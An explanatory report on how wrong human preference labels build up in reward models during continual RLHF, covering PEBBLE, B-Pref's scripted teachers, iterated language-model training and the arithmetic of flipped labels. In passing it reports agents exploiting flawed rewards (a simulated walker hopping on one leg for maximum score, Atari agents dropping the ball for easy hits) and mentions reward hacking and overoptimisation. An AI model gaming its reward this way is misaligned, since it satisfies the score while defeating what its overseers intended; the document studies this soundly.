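# How Noisy Human Feedback Builds Up in Reward Models During Continual Training

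## How does a reward model learn from human judgements while the agent is still training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. Engineers use it when nobody can write a good scoring rule in advance, such as for making a simulated robot walk naturally or a chatbot give helpful answers. People compare or rate examples of the system's behaviour, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their judgements. The system then trains on the reward model's scores, which takes far less human effort than having people judge everything it does.

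The reward model is often trained at the same time as the agent, the system whose behaviour it scores. As the agent improves, people judge its new behaviour, the reward model learns from those judgements, and the agent continues training with the revised scores. Projects usually add new judgements to the old ones, so a mistake made early in training can still affect the scores at the end.

### Reward, policy and value

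Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training changes the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is the discount factor. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a widely used method for training simulated robots from comparisons, sets γ at 0.99. At that setting, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to a discounted total of 100.

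A value estimate is the agent's prediction of this discounted total. A Q-function gives this prediction, called a Q-value, for a particular action in a particular state. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest scheme, in which the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Rewards then affect behaviour only through the value estimates.

Programmers usually write the reward function by hand, and they can easily write a bad one. Lee and colleagues trained Walker, a two-legged simulated robot, on the reward that came with a standard benchmark. The robot earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. After 200 comparisons from a human trainer, another Walker agent learned to use both legs.

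### From comparisons to scores

People find it much easier to say which of two pieces of behaviour is better than to give one a reliable score. So in control tasks, a person usually watches two short clips, called segments, and picks the better one. The recorded choice is called a preference label.

To get from labels to rewards, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things from paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards, R(A) and R(B):

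P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

For a segment, R is the sum of the rewards that the network assigns to each step. If two segments have equal sums, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 2 gives the segment with the higher sum a 1 / (1 + 0.135), or 88%, chance, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%. Adding 10 to both sums leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of the reward. The PEBBLE experiments on walking and running used 50-step segments, so a gap of 2 is an average difference of 0.04 per step, and the label doesn't show which of the 50 steps led to the preference.

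The reward model learns by reducing its cross-entropy loss. For one label, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Suppose the model scores A higher than B by 2, which gives A a probability of about 0.88 and B about 0.12. The loss is about 0.13 if the person chose A and about 2.13 if they chose B. Training averages the loss over many labels and adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. A tie counts as half a preference for each option, and its loss is lowest when the two scores are equal.

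A label pulls on the gap with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model gave that label. In the example, the expected label pulls with strength 0.12 and the surprising one with strength 0.88, over seven times as hard. This strong pull is useful when the model is wrong and the person is right, but it is equally strong when the person has made a mistake, because the loss doesn't distinguish the two cases.

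### One cycle of PEBBLE

PEBBLE is the standard loop in control tasks, and many later methods modify it. An example of the loop is the Walker run, which has a budget of 1,400 comparisons.

The run begins without any labels. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, so clips of its behaviour look alike and people can hardly judge them. For the first 10,000 steps, PEBBLE therefore rewards the agent for novelty instead of task performance. The reward is higher the further a state is from its near neighbours among the states already visited. This is meant to produce varied and coherent movement to show people.

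The program then starts the first feedback round, which consists of one batch of new judgements followed by an update of the reward model. It picks 140 pairs of segments from the agent's stored experience. By default, it draws a large batch of pairs at random and selects those where the reward model's prediction is closest to 50–50, since those answers should be the most informative. A teacher chooses between the two segments in each pair. The program adds the 140 labels to a growing store called the preference buffer, then updates the reward model on small batches drawn from all the labels in the buffer, old and new.

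Next, the program recomputes the rewards stored with the agent's past experience, a step called relabelling, and the agent resumes training. It acts, stores each new experience with its predicted reward, and improves its Q-function and policy using random samples of the stored experience. The next feedback round starts after 20,000 steps, or roughly 20 episodes, and the budget runs out after ten rounds.

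The reward model consists of three small networks trained side by side, each with three layers of 256 units. The program sets their starting weights once, before the first round, and each later update starts from the weights the previous update produced.

With 1,400 labels on each of three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE agents did as well as agents trained directly on the true reward. Those labels came from a scripted teacher, a program that stands in for a person and, in this case, always preferred the segment with the higher true reward. The benchmark results therefore can't show how well the training loop works when some labels are wrong. Lee and colleagues also gave feedback themselves, for an hour at most, and taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, which shows that the method can work with real people.

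### Three separate stores

The software stores the labels separately from the experience they describe. The most common implementation is the code that Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) released with *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) builds on that code and describes its three data stores.

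The replay buffer holds the states and actions from the agent's past experience, along with the rewards that the reward model predicted for them, and is used to learn value estimates. The query buffer is a copy of this experience without the rewards, used only to choose which segments to show people. It is first-in, first-out, so old behaviour eventually drops out. Hu and colleagues set its size at 100 for PEBBLE, but for their own method they cut it to the ten most recent trajectories in most tasks, so that people would judge the agent's current behaviour. The preference buffer holds the pairs of segments that people have already judged, with their labels, and only the reward model trains on it.

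An error can thus be stored in two places, as a wrong label in the preference buffer and as a wrong reward in the replay buffer. Relabelling replaces the stored rewards with the reward model's latest predictions but leaves the labels unchanged. B-Pref also includes a method that uses PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that works only with fresh experience. This method empties its store of experience every cycle but keeps all the labels.

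### Repeated rounds for language models

A language model's policy is its rule for choosing the next word, and people compare two responses to the same prompt instead of two clips. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) describe a single round of training in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A language model already trained on example answers writes two responses to each prompt, a labeller picks the better one, and a reward model learns from these choices with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The language model then trains to increase its reward minus a penalty that grows as its word probabilities move away from their starting values.

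The penalty slows that movement but doesn't stop it. As training goes on, the language model produces text unlike anything in the comparisons, and the reward model still has to score it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that their reward models grew less reliable at high scores and attributed this to a shortage of comparisons between very good responses. They addressed this with iterated RLHF. They trained the best language model they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, mixed the new comparisons with the existing ones, trained new reward models on the mixture, trained new language models on those, and repeated the process.

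This seems to have worked. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models, but these had also had about 20% more data and better training settings. So Bai and colleagues ran a fairer test with two 52-billion-parameter models, each using about 44,000 comparisons. The first model's comparisons all came from the original collection. The second used about 15,000 from that collection, and the rest were comparisons of responses by improved models. Crowdworkers preferred the second model, so fresh comparisons evidently help even when the dataset gets no bigger.

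Old data can stay in the training mix for a long time. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that Anthropic typically ran its rounds weekly, while Meta's Llama 2 project began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the mix throughout RLHF. Meta still works in rounds. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The Bradley-Terry reward models used in that work start from the weights of Llama 3.1 70B and train on consolidated sets of annotators' preferences.

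PEBBLE keeps updating the same reward network throughout training, whereas Bai and colleagues trained new models in each round. Wolf and colleagues likewise restart the reward model from the same base model every time, while varying how they combine the data from different rounds. This difference matters when someone finds a batch of bad labels and deletes it. If the reward model restarts, the next one trains without those labels, so they don't affect it directly. In PEBBLE, the bad labels have already changed the network's weights, and deleting them from the buffer doesn't reverse that change, so later training has to correct it.

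Restarting the reward model may not remove the effects of its earlier errors, because some pipelines continue training the previous round's language model instead of going back to the original. Behaviors the language model learned from a faulty reward model then carry over and shape the responses that people compare next.

### Ratings in real time

Comparing clips takes people away from watching the agent live. Some systems instead have a person watch the agent as it learns and score it continually. In TAMER, an early example, the person gives a rating of −1, 0 or 1. In GUIDE, the person hovers a mouse over a window, and the cursor's position gives a score between −1 and 1 at every step.

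Systems use the rating in different ways. Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER, treats it as the full value of an action, so the agent picks the action with the highest predicted rating and doesn't add up future ratings or rewards. GUIDE treats the rating as the reward for a single step and adds it to any reward from the task itself, such as 10 points for finding a treasure in a maze. The person's ratings then count toward the value estimates like any other reward.

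Zhang and colleagues tested GUIDE with 50 adults who had no prior training in the tasks. While each person rated the agent, for up to ten minutes per task, a second network learned to predict the ratings from the state and the action. It learned by regression, reducing the difference between its predicted ratings and the person's actual ones. After the person left, the network supplied the ratings for another ten minutes of training. Any errors it had learned by then remained, because it received no further human ratings.

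Regression treats each rating as a measurement on a fixed scale, but people find it hard to rate that consistently. If someone becomes stricter about everything halfway through, their early and late ratings are no longer comparable. Comparisons avoid this problem because the person judges both clips in a pair equally strictly, but they still become inconsistent if the person changes what they are looking for.

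### Random error, systematic error and drift

Drift is a change over time in the standard a person uses to judge. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, give the example of an agent searching for an object. An observer may reward it for wandering at first but mark down the same wandering later, when it should be heading for the goal. Both ratings are deliberate, but they give the reward model contradictory data about the same behaviour. Ji and Chen plotted one participant's GUIDE ratings and found that similar stretches of behaviour had very different scores in both maze tasks, and less obviously so in a bowling game. The plot shows that the ratings were inconsistent, but it can't separate drift from carelessness because its colours represent the rating, not when the participant gave it.

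Carelessness comes closer to random error, where chance flips a label regardless of the behaviour shown. Lee and colleagues imitate it in B-Pref with a scripted teacher that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Another of their teachers chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the reward gap multiplied by a "rationality constant". When the constant is zero, the teacher answers at random, and when it is very high, the teacher always picks the better segment. In between, it errs mostly when the two segments have similar rewards. This is probably nearer to how people behave, but it doesn't quite fit the strict definition of random error.

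Systematic error means labels that are wrong in the same direction for the same kind of behaviour. B-Pref has a short-sighted teacher that gives more weight to the end of a clip, with each step counting for 90% as much as the one after it. Over 50 steps, the first ends up with about 0.6% of the weight of the last. This teacher will tend to prefer a robot that stumbles and then recovers to one that walks well and trips at the end, even if the second covered more ground. With text, a familiar case is a preference for longer answers. Lambert warns in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is one of several biases that can pass from the preference data into the finished model. Collecting more labels helps to average out random error, but it doesn't reduce a bias that every new label shares.

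### A store that only grows

All these errors end up in the preference buffer, and in the basic PEBBLE loop they stay there, because after creating the buffer the algorithm only adds labels to it. It has no step for removing or rechecking them.

The oldest entries date from when the agent performed worst. PEBBLE's exploration phase makes the first clips more varied, but it rewards novelty rather than progress on the task, so a person may still have to compare two clips in which the agent fails to walk. Companies that buy preference data have a related problem with their labellers. Lambert describes a typical contract in which data arrives in weekly batches over six weeks, with the first batch used partly for calibration, and expects buyers to discard more of the early data because of poor quality. People make that decision outside the training loop, which does not discard early data itself.

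Old labels can be at least as good as new ones. Bai and colleagues' final reward model matched 74% of human choices in the original collection but only 67% of choices between responses from the latest models, because good responses are harder to tell apart. Early labels are a problem because they stay in use the longest and concern behaviour that the agent no longer produces if training has gone well.

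## How often are human judgements wrong, and how much harm does that do?

### Are early judgements worse?

We have good reasons to expect more wrong labels early in training than later, but hardly any measurements. The most concrete reason is that clips of an untrained agent look alike, so a choice between them gives the reward model very little information. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues ran into this problem in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), when they trained agents to play nine Atari games from comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from comparisons alone but did far better after first learning to imitate an expert player.

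A comparison can be uninformative without being wrong, but if people choose roughly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, they also make more errors when two clips are nearly alike. Under that model, a person picks the worse clip 12% of the time when the clips' true rewards differ by 2, and 45% of the time when they differ by 0.2. Clips can also be nearly alike late in training, once both are good, as the responses from Bai and colleagues' latest models apparently were. So the similarity of the clips probably affects the error rate more than the stage of training does.

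People also need time to work out what they want. Someone who has only seen a robot fall over doesn't know how well it might walk, or which faults will matter later. This is plausible, and companies that buy preference data act on it when they use a vendor's first batch for calibration.

Even a correct early label becomes less useful once the agent no longer behaves as it did when the label was collected. For example, knowing which of two falls was the better attempt does little to teach an agent to walk.

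Some projects collect many of their labels early, which matters if early labels are worse. Ibarz and colleagues collected 500 labels before the main training began and then gradually slowed the rate of collection. By their formula, about a third of the 6,800 labels arrived in the first tenth of training. But they report only one range of error rates for all their human labels, so we can't tell whether the early ones were worse.

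### B-Pref's scripted teachers

To count mistakes, researchers need to know the right answers, and with human judgements they usually don't. Most experiments therefore use scripted teachers. Lee and colleagues built the ones in B-Pref from a single formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β·S(A)) / [exp(β·S(A)) + exp(β·S(B))]

S is a weighted sum of the true rewards in a segment, S = Σ γ^(H−t) · r_t, where H is the number of steps in the segment and r_t is the true reward at step t. The γ here describes the teacher's memory and has nothing to do with the agent's discount factor. β is the rationality constant. Lee and colleagues change one setting at a time:

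| Teacher | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1 | Always picks the segment with the higher true reward |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | Picks according to the formula, so it errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Picks like the oracle, then flips the label with probability ε |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Picks the higher weighted sum, which favours a good ending |
| Skip | δ > 0 | Discards the pair if both true rewards are below δ |
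| Equal | δ > 0 | Records a tie if the true rewards differ by less than δ |

The threshold δ is a tenth of the current agent's average reward over a clip of that length, so it rises as the agent improves. If an agent earns 400 in a 1,000-step episode, it earns 20 on average in a 50-step clip, and δ is 2. Early in training, when the agent might earn only 40 per episode, δ is 0.2.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and PrefPPO, their PPO-based method, on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods learned fairly well from the oracle, skip and equal teachers, but often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. On the four-legged walking robot, the skip and equal teachers were more useful than the oracle. This suggests that forcing a choice between two poor or nearly identical clips harms learning even when the choice is correct, which is relevant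 to the first feedback rounds. Lee and colleagues draw no separate conclusion about the myopic teacher.

The mistake and stochastic teachers do harm in different ways. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper that tests both, notes that a stochastic teacher is unbiased but unreliable on close pairs, while a mistake teacher mislabels easy and hard pairs alike and so adds labels that no reward function can explain. Suppose a mistake teacher with a 10% error rate compares three clips, where A is better than B and B is better than C. It prefers the better clip in every pair 90% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 90% chance requires a reward gap of 2.2, so A must be 2.2 above B, and B must be 2.2 above C. A is then 4.4 above C, which implies a 98.8% chance of preferring A to C. The teacher's labels show only 90%, so the reward model can't match all three pairs exactly and has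 to compromise.

### Does a 10% error rate do serious harm?

In B-Pref, the mistake teacher flips 10% of labels, and Lee and colleagues say that performance "often" suffers when teachers give wrong labels. They show the loss only in plots, don't quantify it in the text, and don't say that it happens in every task. Later papers often cite B-Pref for the stronger claim that flipping 10% of the labels significantly harms performance. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025), for example, cites both B-Pref and a 2024 paper by Cheng and colleagues for this claim. B-Pref's appendix lists the mistake teacher's error rate as zero, which would make it identical to the oracle, but this is almost certainly a misprint, since the main text gives 0.1.

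The Atari study suggests the opposite. Ibarz and colleagues hired contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning and told them to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. The contractors made mistakes on 5% to 10% of their labels. The paper doesn't explain how mistakes were counted, but the standard was probably the game score, which the scripted teacher in the same study used. At that rate, the full schedule of 6,800 labels would include 340 to 680 wrong ones.

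Ibarz and colleagues also tested the effect of such errors by training agents on scripted labels with mistakes added at several rates. Error rates of 5–10% made little difference in most games and did serious harm only in Montezuma's Revenge. The player rarely scores in that game, so in a large share of pairs neither clip contains any points and the label is a tie. That leaves few labels from which the reward model can learn what earns points, so each wrong one presumably has a larger effect.

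The mild results in the other games may be partly due to how the reward model was trained. Ibarz and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, so they replaced the model's predicted probability P with 0.9P + 0.05 in the loss. This reduces the influence of labels that strongly contradict the model. For example, if the model scores the rejected option 6 points above the chosen one, the size of the gradient with respect to the score difference is almost 1 under the ordinary loss but about 0.04 under the adjusted loss.

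Lee and colleagues tested label smoothing, which they describe as following this practice, and found only marginal gains. However, they softened the labels instead of the predictions, using 0.95 and 0.05 in place of 1 and 0. With that version, the same unlikely label still pulls with a strength of about 0.95, so their result is weak evidence of how well the Atari method works.

### Disagreement with the score is not always a mistake

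Agents trained on the contractors' labels did clearly worse than agents trained on scripted labels in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Some of the gap comes from careless mistakes, and some from contractors wanting something other than a high score. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so it was sometimes worth it for the agent to drop the ball and get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which the game score ignores, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. They were probably trying to help, but this preference trapped agents in repetitive, pointless behaviour.

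The person meant every one of these labels, even though they are systematic errors when measured against the game score. A method that "corrected" them would overrule the person whose wishes the reward model is supposed to capture.

The highest error rates in the literature need the same caution. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, checked two sets of human labels for Adroit Pen, a task in which a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen. The labels contradicted the programmed reward 60% of the time in one set and 55% in the other. Yang and colleagues call the labels exceptionally noisy and say they limited their method's performance.

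Random labels would contradict the reward about 50% of the time, so carelessness alone can't explain a true rate of 60%. Each dataset has only 100 pairs, which gives a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, so the 55% can't be distinguished from chance and the 60% barely can. Rajaram and colleagues report that experts provided the human labels in this collection. Experts trying to apply the programmed reward should agree with it more than half the time, so it seems more likely that they were judging by something else, or that 100-step clips of a pen in a hand are very hard to compare.

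The programmed reward is an imperfect standard too, as the Walker that learned to hop on one leg showed. In one of the simulated kitchen tasks that Rajaram and colleagues used, an agent trained on the programmed reward scored 45, while three of the four methods trained on human labels scored between 59 and 65. The results varied a lot between runs, but they show that labels can differ from the programmed reward without producing a worse agent, even when that reward is used to score the agent.

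### Error rates in language-model data

Language models usually have no programmed reward to check human judgements against, so researchers measure how often people agree with each other. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) puts typical agreement at about 60% to 70%, based on two figures from earlier work. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time, and OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

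Estimating an error rate from an agreement rate requires assumptions about how people err. If two people each err independently at a rate e, the probability that they are both right or both wrong, and so agree, is (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 72.6% then implies that each errs about 16% of the time, and agreement of 63% implies about 25%. But if the Anthropic researchers in the 63% comparison were always right, the crowdworkers' error rate would be 37%. People who share a bias, such as a taste for long answers, can also agree often and still both be wrong. If they have different tastes instead, much of their disagreement isn't error.

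Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same labels from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons, and averaged their scores. In about 25% of pairs, the response that the human had rejected scored higher on average, even though the models had trained on those labels. In one such pair, someone asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the human label marks "That's a tough one" as better than a paragraph of sensible advice.

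Not all of that 25% is wrong. Wang, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel a separate validation set, sorted in the same way. GPT-4 agreed with only 16% of the human labels in the 500 pairs where the reward models contradicted the label most strongly, and with 96% in the 500 where they supported it most strongly. Where the gap was close to zero, agreement was 54%, so those pairs may have no right answer. GPT-4 can also be wrong and may share biases with the reward models.

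*RLTHF* (2025) offers a rough check on how many labels are wrong, because it tested the effect of changing them. The researchers reversed the labels that their model contradicted, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR, a dataset of summary comparisons. They then trained language models directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The models trained on the changed labels beat the starting model more often than those trained on the original labels did. If each reversal counts equally, more than half of the reversals must have been right, so the error rate would be above 12% for HH-RLHF and above 10% for TL;DR.

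*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work for higher estimates of 20% to 40% in real datasets. A single number is probably too simple for most of these datasets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested ways of labelling comparisons against a human-verified set and found that people working alone matched the verified labels less often than people working with a language model. The difference was largest on objective tasks, where a model with tools can check the answer. The paper also warns that some preferences are ill-defined or differ from person to person.

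Crowd-sourced labels for control tasks may have this problem too. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that none of the methods it tested fit such labels well, possibly because the annotators wanted different things. Replacing people with a model doesn't necessarily help. In *TREND* (2025), a vision-language model judged images of the robot, and up to 40% of its labels were wrong.

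### What random flips do to a reward model

If the labels are wrong at random, the effect on a reward model with unlimited data is easy to calculate. Wang, Liu and colleagues give the formula. Let p be the true chance that people prefer A, and η the share of labels that chance flips. The reward model then learns the probability

(1 − η)·p + η·(1 − p)

Converting this back into a score gap with the Bradley-Terry formula gives the following:

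| Labels flipped | True gap of 2 becomes | True gap of 4 becomes | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 4.0 | no limit |
| 10% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The better item keeps the higher score as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, but the gap between the scores shrinks, and large gaps shrink most. A gap of 4 is twice a gap of 2 with clean labels but only a third larger when 20% of labels are flipped, so the reward model can hardly distinguish a big improvement from a moderate one.

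In real datasets, which are finite, flipped labels do harm mainly by cancelling correct ones. With an error rate η, the useful signal per label falls to 1 − 2η of its original strength, and the number of labels needed to distinguish that signal from chance variation grows roughly with 1/(1 − 2η)². By this rule of thumb, 2,000 labels are equivalent to about 1,280 clean ones at a 10% error rate, 720 at 20%, and 80 at 40%, so the proportional loss gets steeper as the error rate rises.

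### What the experiments show

The experiments mostly fit that prediction. Yang and colleagues trained agents from fixed recordings of behaviour, using 2,000 scripted comparisons, and flipped a share of the labels. On the simulated two-legged Walker, their method's performance held until 20% of the labels were flipped and then dropped noticeably. On the four-legged Quadruped, it declined gradually from the start. Near 50%, where labels carry almost no information, every method they tested did badly. In a separate Quadruped test, cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 reduced performance by only about 10%. The agents evidently had more labels than they needed, which may be why they tolerated so many wrong ones.

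Rajaram and colleagues added random flips to human labels for simulated hopping, walking and kitchen tasks. They compared their own method, SARA, with several others. SARA rewards behaviour for resembling the preferred clips as a group and doesn't use the individual pairings. Preference Transformer learns a Bradley-Terry reward, and DPPO trains the policy without a reward model. Averaging their results over six tasks gives these scores:

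| Extra labels flipped | Preference Transformer | DPPO | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.8 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 68.2 | 78.0 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 55.3 | 77.7 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 51.7 | 70.7 |

On average, a further 10% of wrong labels did almost no harm, although Rajaram and colleagues repeat the claim that 10% is enough to cause significant damage. The harm starts at 20% for two of the methods and at 40% for SARA. Results on individual tasks follow this pattern much less closely. In one hopping task, DPPO scored 100 at 10%, 29 at 20% and 55 at 40%, so some of the variation must be due to chance.

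The percentages in the table also understate the total error because they exclude the mistakes people made before the researchers added more. If 15% of the original labels were wrong, flipping 10% of all the labels at random would bring the total to 22%.

A more serious problem with these scores is that an agent can do well on such tasks with a bad reward. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) explain in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that this is a known weakness of D4RL, the collection of recordings that Rajaram and colleagues used. Training algorithms for recorded data keep the agent close to the recorded behaviour, so if that behaviour is good, the agent will be fairly good even when the reward is random, constant or negative.

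This can hide a lot of damage to the reward model, as Rajaram and colleagues' own measurements show. In a walking task with many expert recordings, they measured how closely the Preference Transformer's rewards tracked the programmed ones. The correlation was 0.50 with no added errors, 0.33 at 10%, 0.11 at 20% and −0.14 at 40%. The agent's score stayed at 109 to 110 up to 20% and fell to 94 at 40%, so the score alone would not have revealed that a third of the correlation was already gone at 10%. The Adroit recordings also belong to D4RL, which may be how agents trained on labels that mostly contradict the reward still did well there.

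Choi and colleagues collected new data on which a wrong reward leads to a bad agent, then flipped up to 30% of the labels. Their method, which places each clip in a ranked list by comparing it with several others, lost less performance from the flipped labels than ordinary pairwise training did. In a lever-pulling task, it did better with 30% of labels flipped than pairwise training did with none. The error rate at which performance breaks down therefore depends on the method and the task as well as on the labels, so a general threshold of 10% or 20% would be misleading.

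The evidence for language models is thinner. Rajaram and colleagues report that, in a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues, Bradley-Terry reward models performed worse than a simpler classifier once the error rate passed 10%, though they may still be useful above that rate. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested their corrected loss with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped, and it outperformed existing methods.

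Wang, Zheng and colleagues studied the errors already in HH-RLHF instead of adding new ones. They sorted the training data by how strongly their ten reward models supported each label, then trained a new model on each tenth. Training on the two tenths with the least support made models worse at predicting held-out human choices. Models trained on the next two were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and the other six tenths improved predictions. Real errors in this dataset seem to cluster in particular pairs, a pattern that random flips don't reproduce.

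### Most tests spread the errors evenly

None of these experiments varies the error rate during training. B-Pref's mistake teacher flips 10% of labels in every feedback round. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, fix the rate at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, though in some of their tests the errors depend on what the clips look like. For language models, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard procedure as flipping a fixed share of pairs chosen uniformly from the whole dataset. Rajaram, Yang and Choi and their colleagues use recorded behaviour for their main tests, so those tests have no early and late rounds to compare. A study that varies the rate may exist, but it isn't among the commonly cited ones.

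Some tests come close to showing whether the timing of wrong labels matters. The stochastic teacher's error rate depends on how similar the clips are, so it changes as the agent improves, but Lee and colleagues don't report it by round. They also tried asking for twice or half as many labels at the start, and found no large gain from either in most tasks. This shows that the timing of correct labels matters little, but all the labels in that test came from the oracle and were correct, so the effect of when wrong labels arrive is still unknown.

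A direct test would keep the number of wrong labels fixed and change only when they arrive. With the Walker run's 1,400 comparisons, for instance, one set of runs could spread 140 wrong labels evenly over the ten rounds. A second set could put all 140 in the first two rounds, making half the labels in those rounds wrong, and a third could put them all in the last two. The overall error rate would be 10% every time, so any difference in the agents' true returns would come from the timing.

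## How much do old wrong labels count as the buffer grows?

In the basic PEBBLE loop, a label from the first round has the same chance of entering a training batch as one from the latest round. If most wrong labels arrive early, later rounds dilute them but don't remove them. For a reward model with plenty of data, we can calculate this dilution with simple arithmetic. The effect is harder to predict when the buffer is small, because a network can memorise individual labels.

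### The pooled error rate

Suppose the buffer holds n₁ early labels with error rate e₁ and n₂ later labels with error rate e₂. The error rate of the whole buffer is the weighted average:

pooled error rate = (n₁·e₁ + n₂·e₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

Suppose a person labels 100 pairs in each feedback round and gets 40% of them wrong in each of the first five rounds and 10% wrong after that. These rates are invented for illustration. The last two columns of the table come from applying the random-error formula in the previous section to the pooled error rate.

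| After round | Labels | Wrong labels | Pooled error rate | True gap of 2 becomes | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 200 | 40% | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 250 | 25% | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| 15 | 1,500 | 300 | 20% | 0.99 | 1.39 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 450 | 15% | 1.19 | 1.73 |

The pooled error rate falls quickly at first and then very slowly. After N rounds (with N at least five) it is 0.1 + 1.5/N, so the total number of rounds has to double to halve the excess over 10%. Reaching 11% would take 150 rounds and 15,000 labels, over ten times the label budget of the Walker run. At round 15, the person has been right 90% of the time for ten rounds, but two thirds of the wrong labels in the buffer still come from the first five rounds.

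Keeping the early labels can be worse than dropping them. As a rule of thumb, a label's value scales with (1 − 2η)², where η is the error rate. By this rule, the 1,500 labels at round 15 are equivalent to 540 clean ones, while the 1,000 later labels alone would be equivalent to 640. This is one reason to consider giving old labels less weight.

The pooled rate is an average over the whole buffer. If the early labels cover behaviour that the later ones don't, the error rate for that behaviour stays at 40% no matter how many labels are added later.

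### Random error shrinks gaps but keeps the order

Rearranging the random-error formula shows why learned gaps have an upper limit. With p as the true chance of preferring A and η as the share of flipped labels, the observed share favouring A is

η + (1 − 2η)·p

The observed share lies between η and 1 − η. If η is 0.2 and the true gap is 2, the observed share is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.73, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.99. Even if everyone prefers A, the observed share is only 0.8, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39. As long as η is below 50%, the observed share is above one half whenever p is, so the order stays the same.

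The observed share also changes linearly with η. So if the early and late labels cover the same kinds of pairs, a buffer with 40% errors early and 10% later gives the same expected shares as a buffer with 20% errors throughout. With unlimited data, the timing of random errors then makes no difference to the final reward model. If timing does matter, it must be because early errors change the agent's behaviour in the meantime, or because of how the network trains on a limited number of labels.

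The formula assumes that a label is equally likely to be wrong whichever item is better. This assumption is less restrictive if the program places the items at random. Someone who favours the clip on the left might make errors 30% of the time when the right-hand clip is better and 10% of the time when the left-hand one is, but random placement averages these rates to 20%. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a general version of this result.

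It matters more that people, like B-Pref's stochastic teacher, probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) also argues. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) varies this noise with a temperature that divides every reward gap. Doubling the temperature turns a pair that people label correctly 90% of the time into one they label correctly 75% of the time. The learned gaps all halve, but their ratios stay the same and their size has no upper limit.

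In principle, an agent that simply maximises reward would behave the same after such a change, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy. In practice, the labels also contain less information. In a small grid-world test, the paper's method worked adequately at a temperature of 1.1 but did worse when the temperature doubled.

### Measured gaps shrink too

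The results so far come only from derivation. The closest experimental check is in *Aligning to Illusions*, where Wu (2026) trained two reward models, DeBERTa (a small text model with 86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), on HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs after randomly swapping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. As the share of swapped labels rose, the average gap in reward between the chosen and rejected responses in the test set fell steadily. The gap halved when about 16% of labels were swapped for DeBERTa and about 33% for Gemma.

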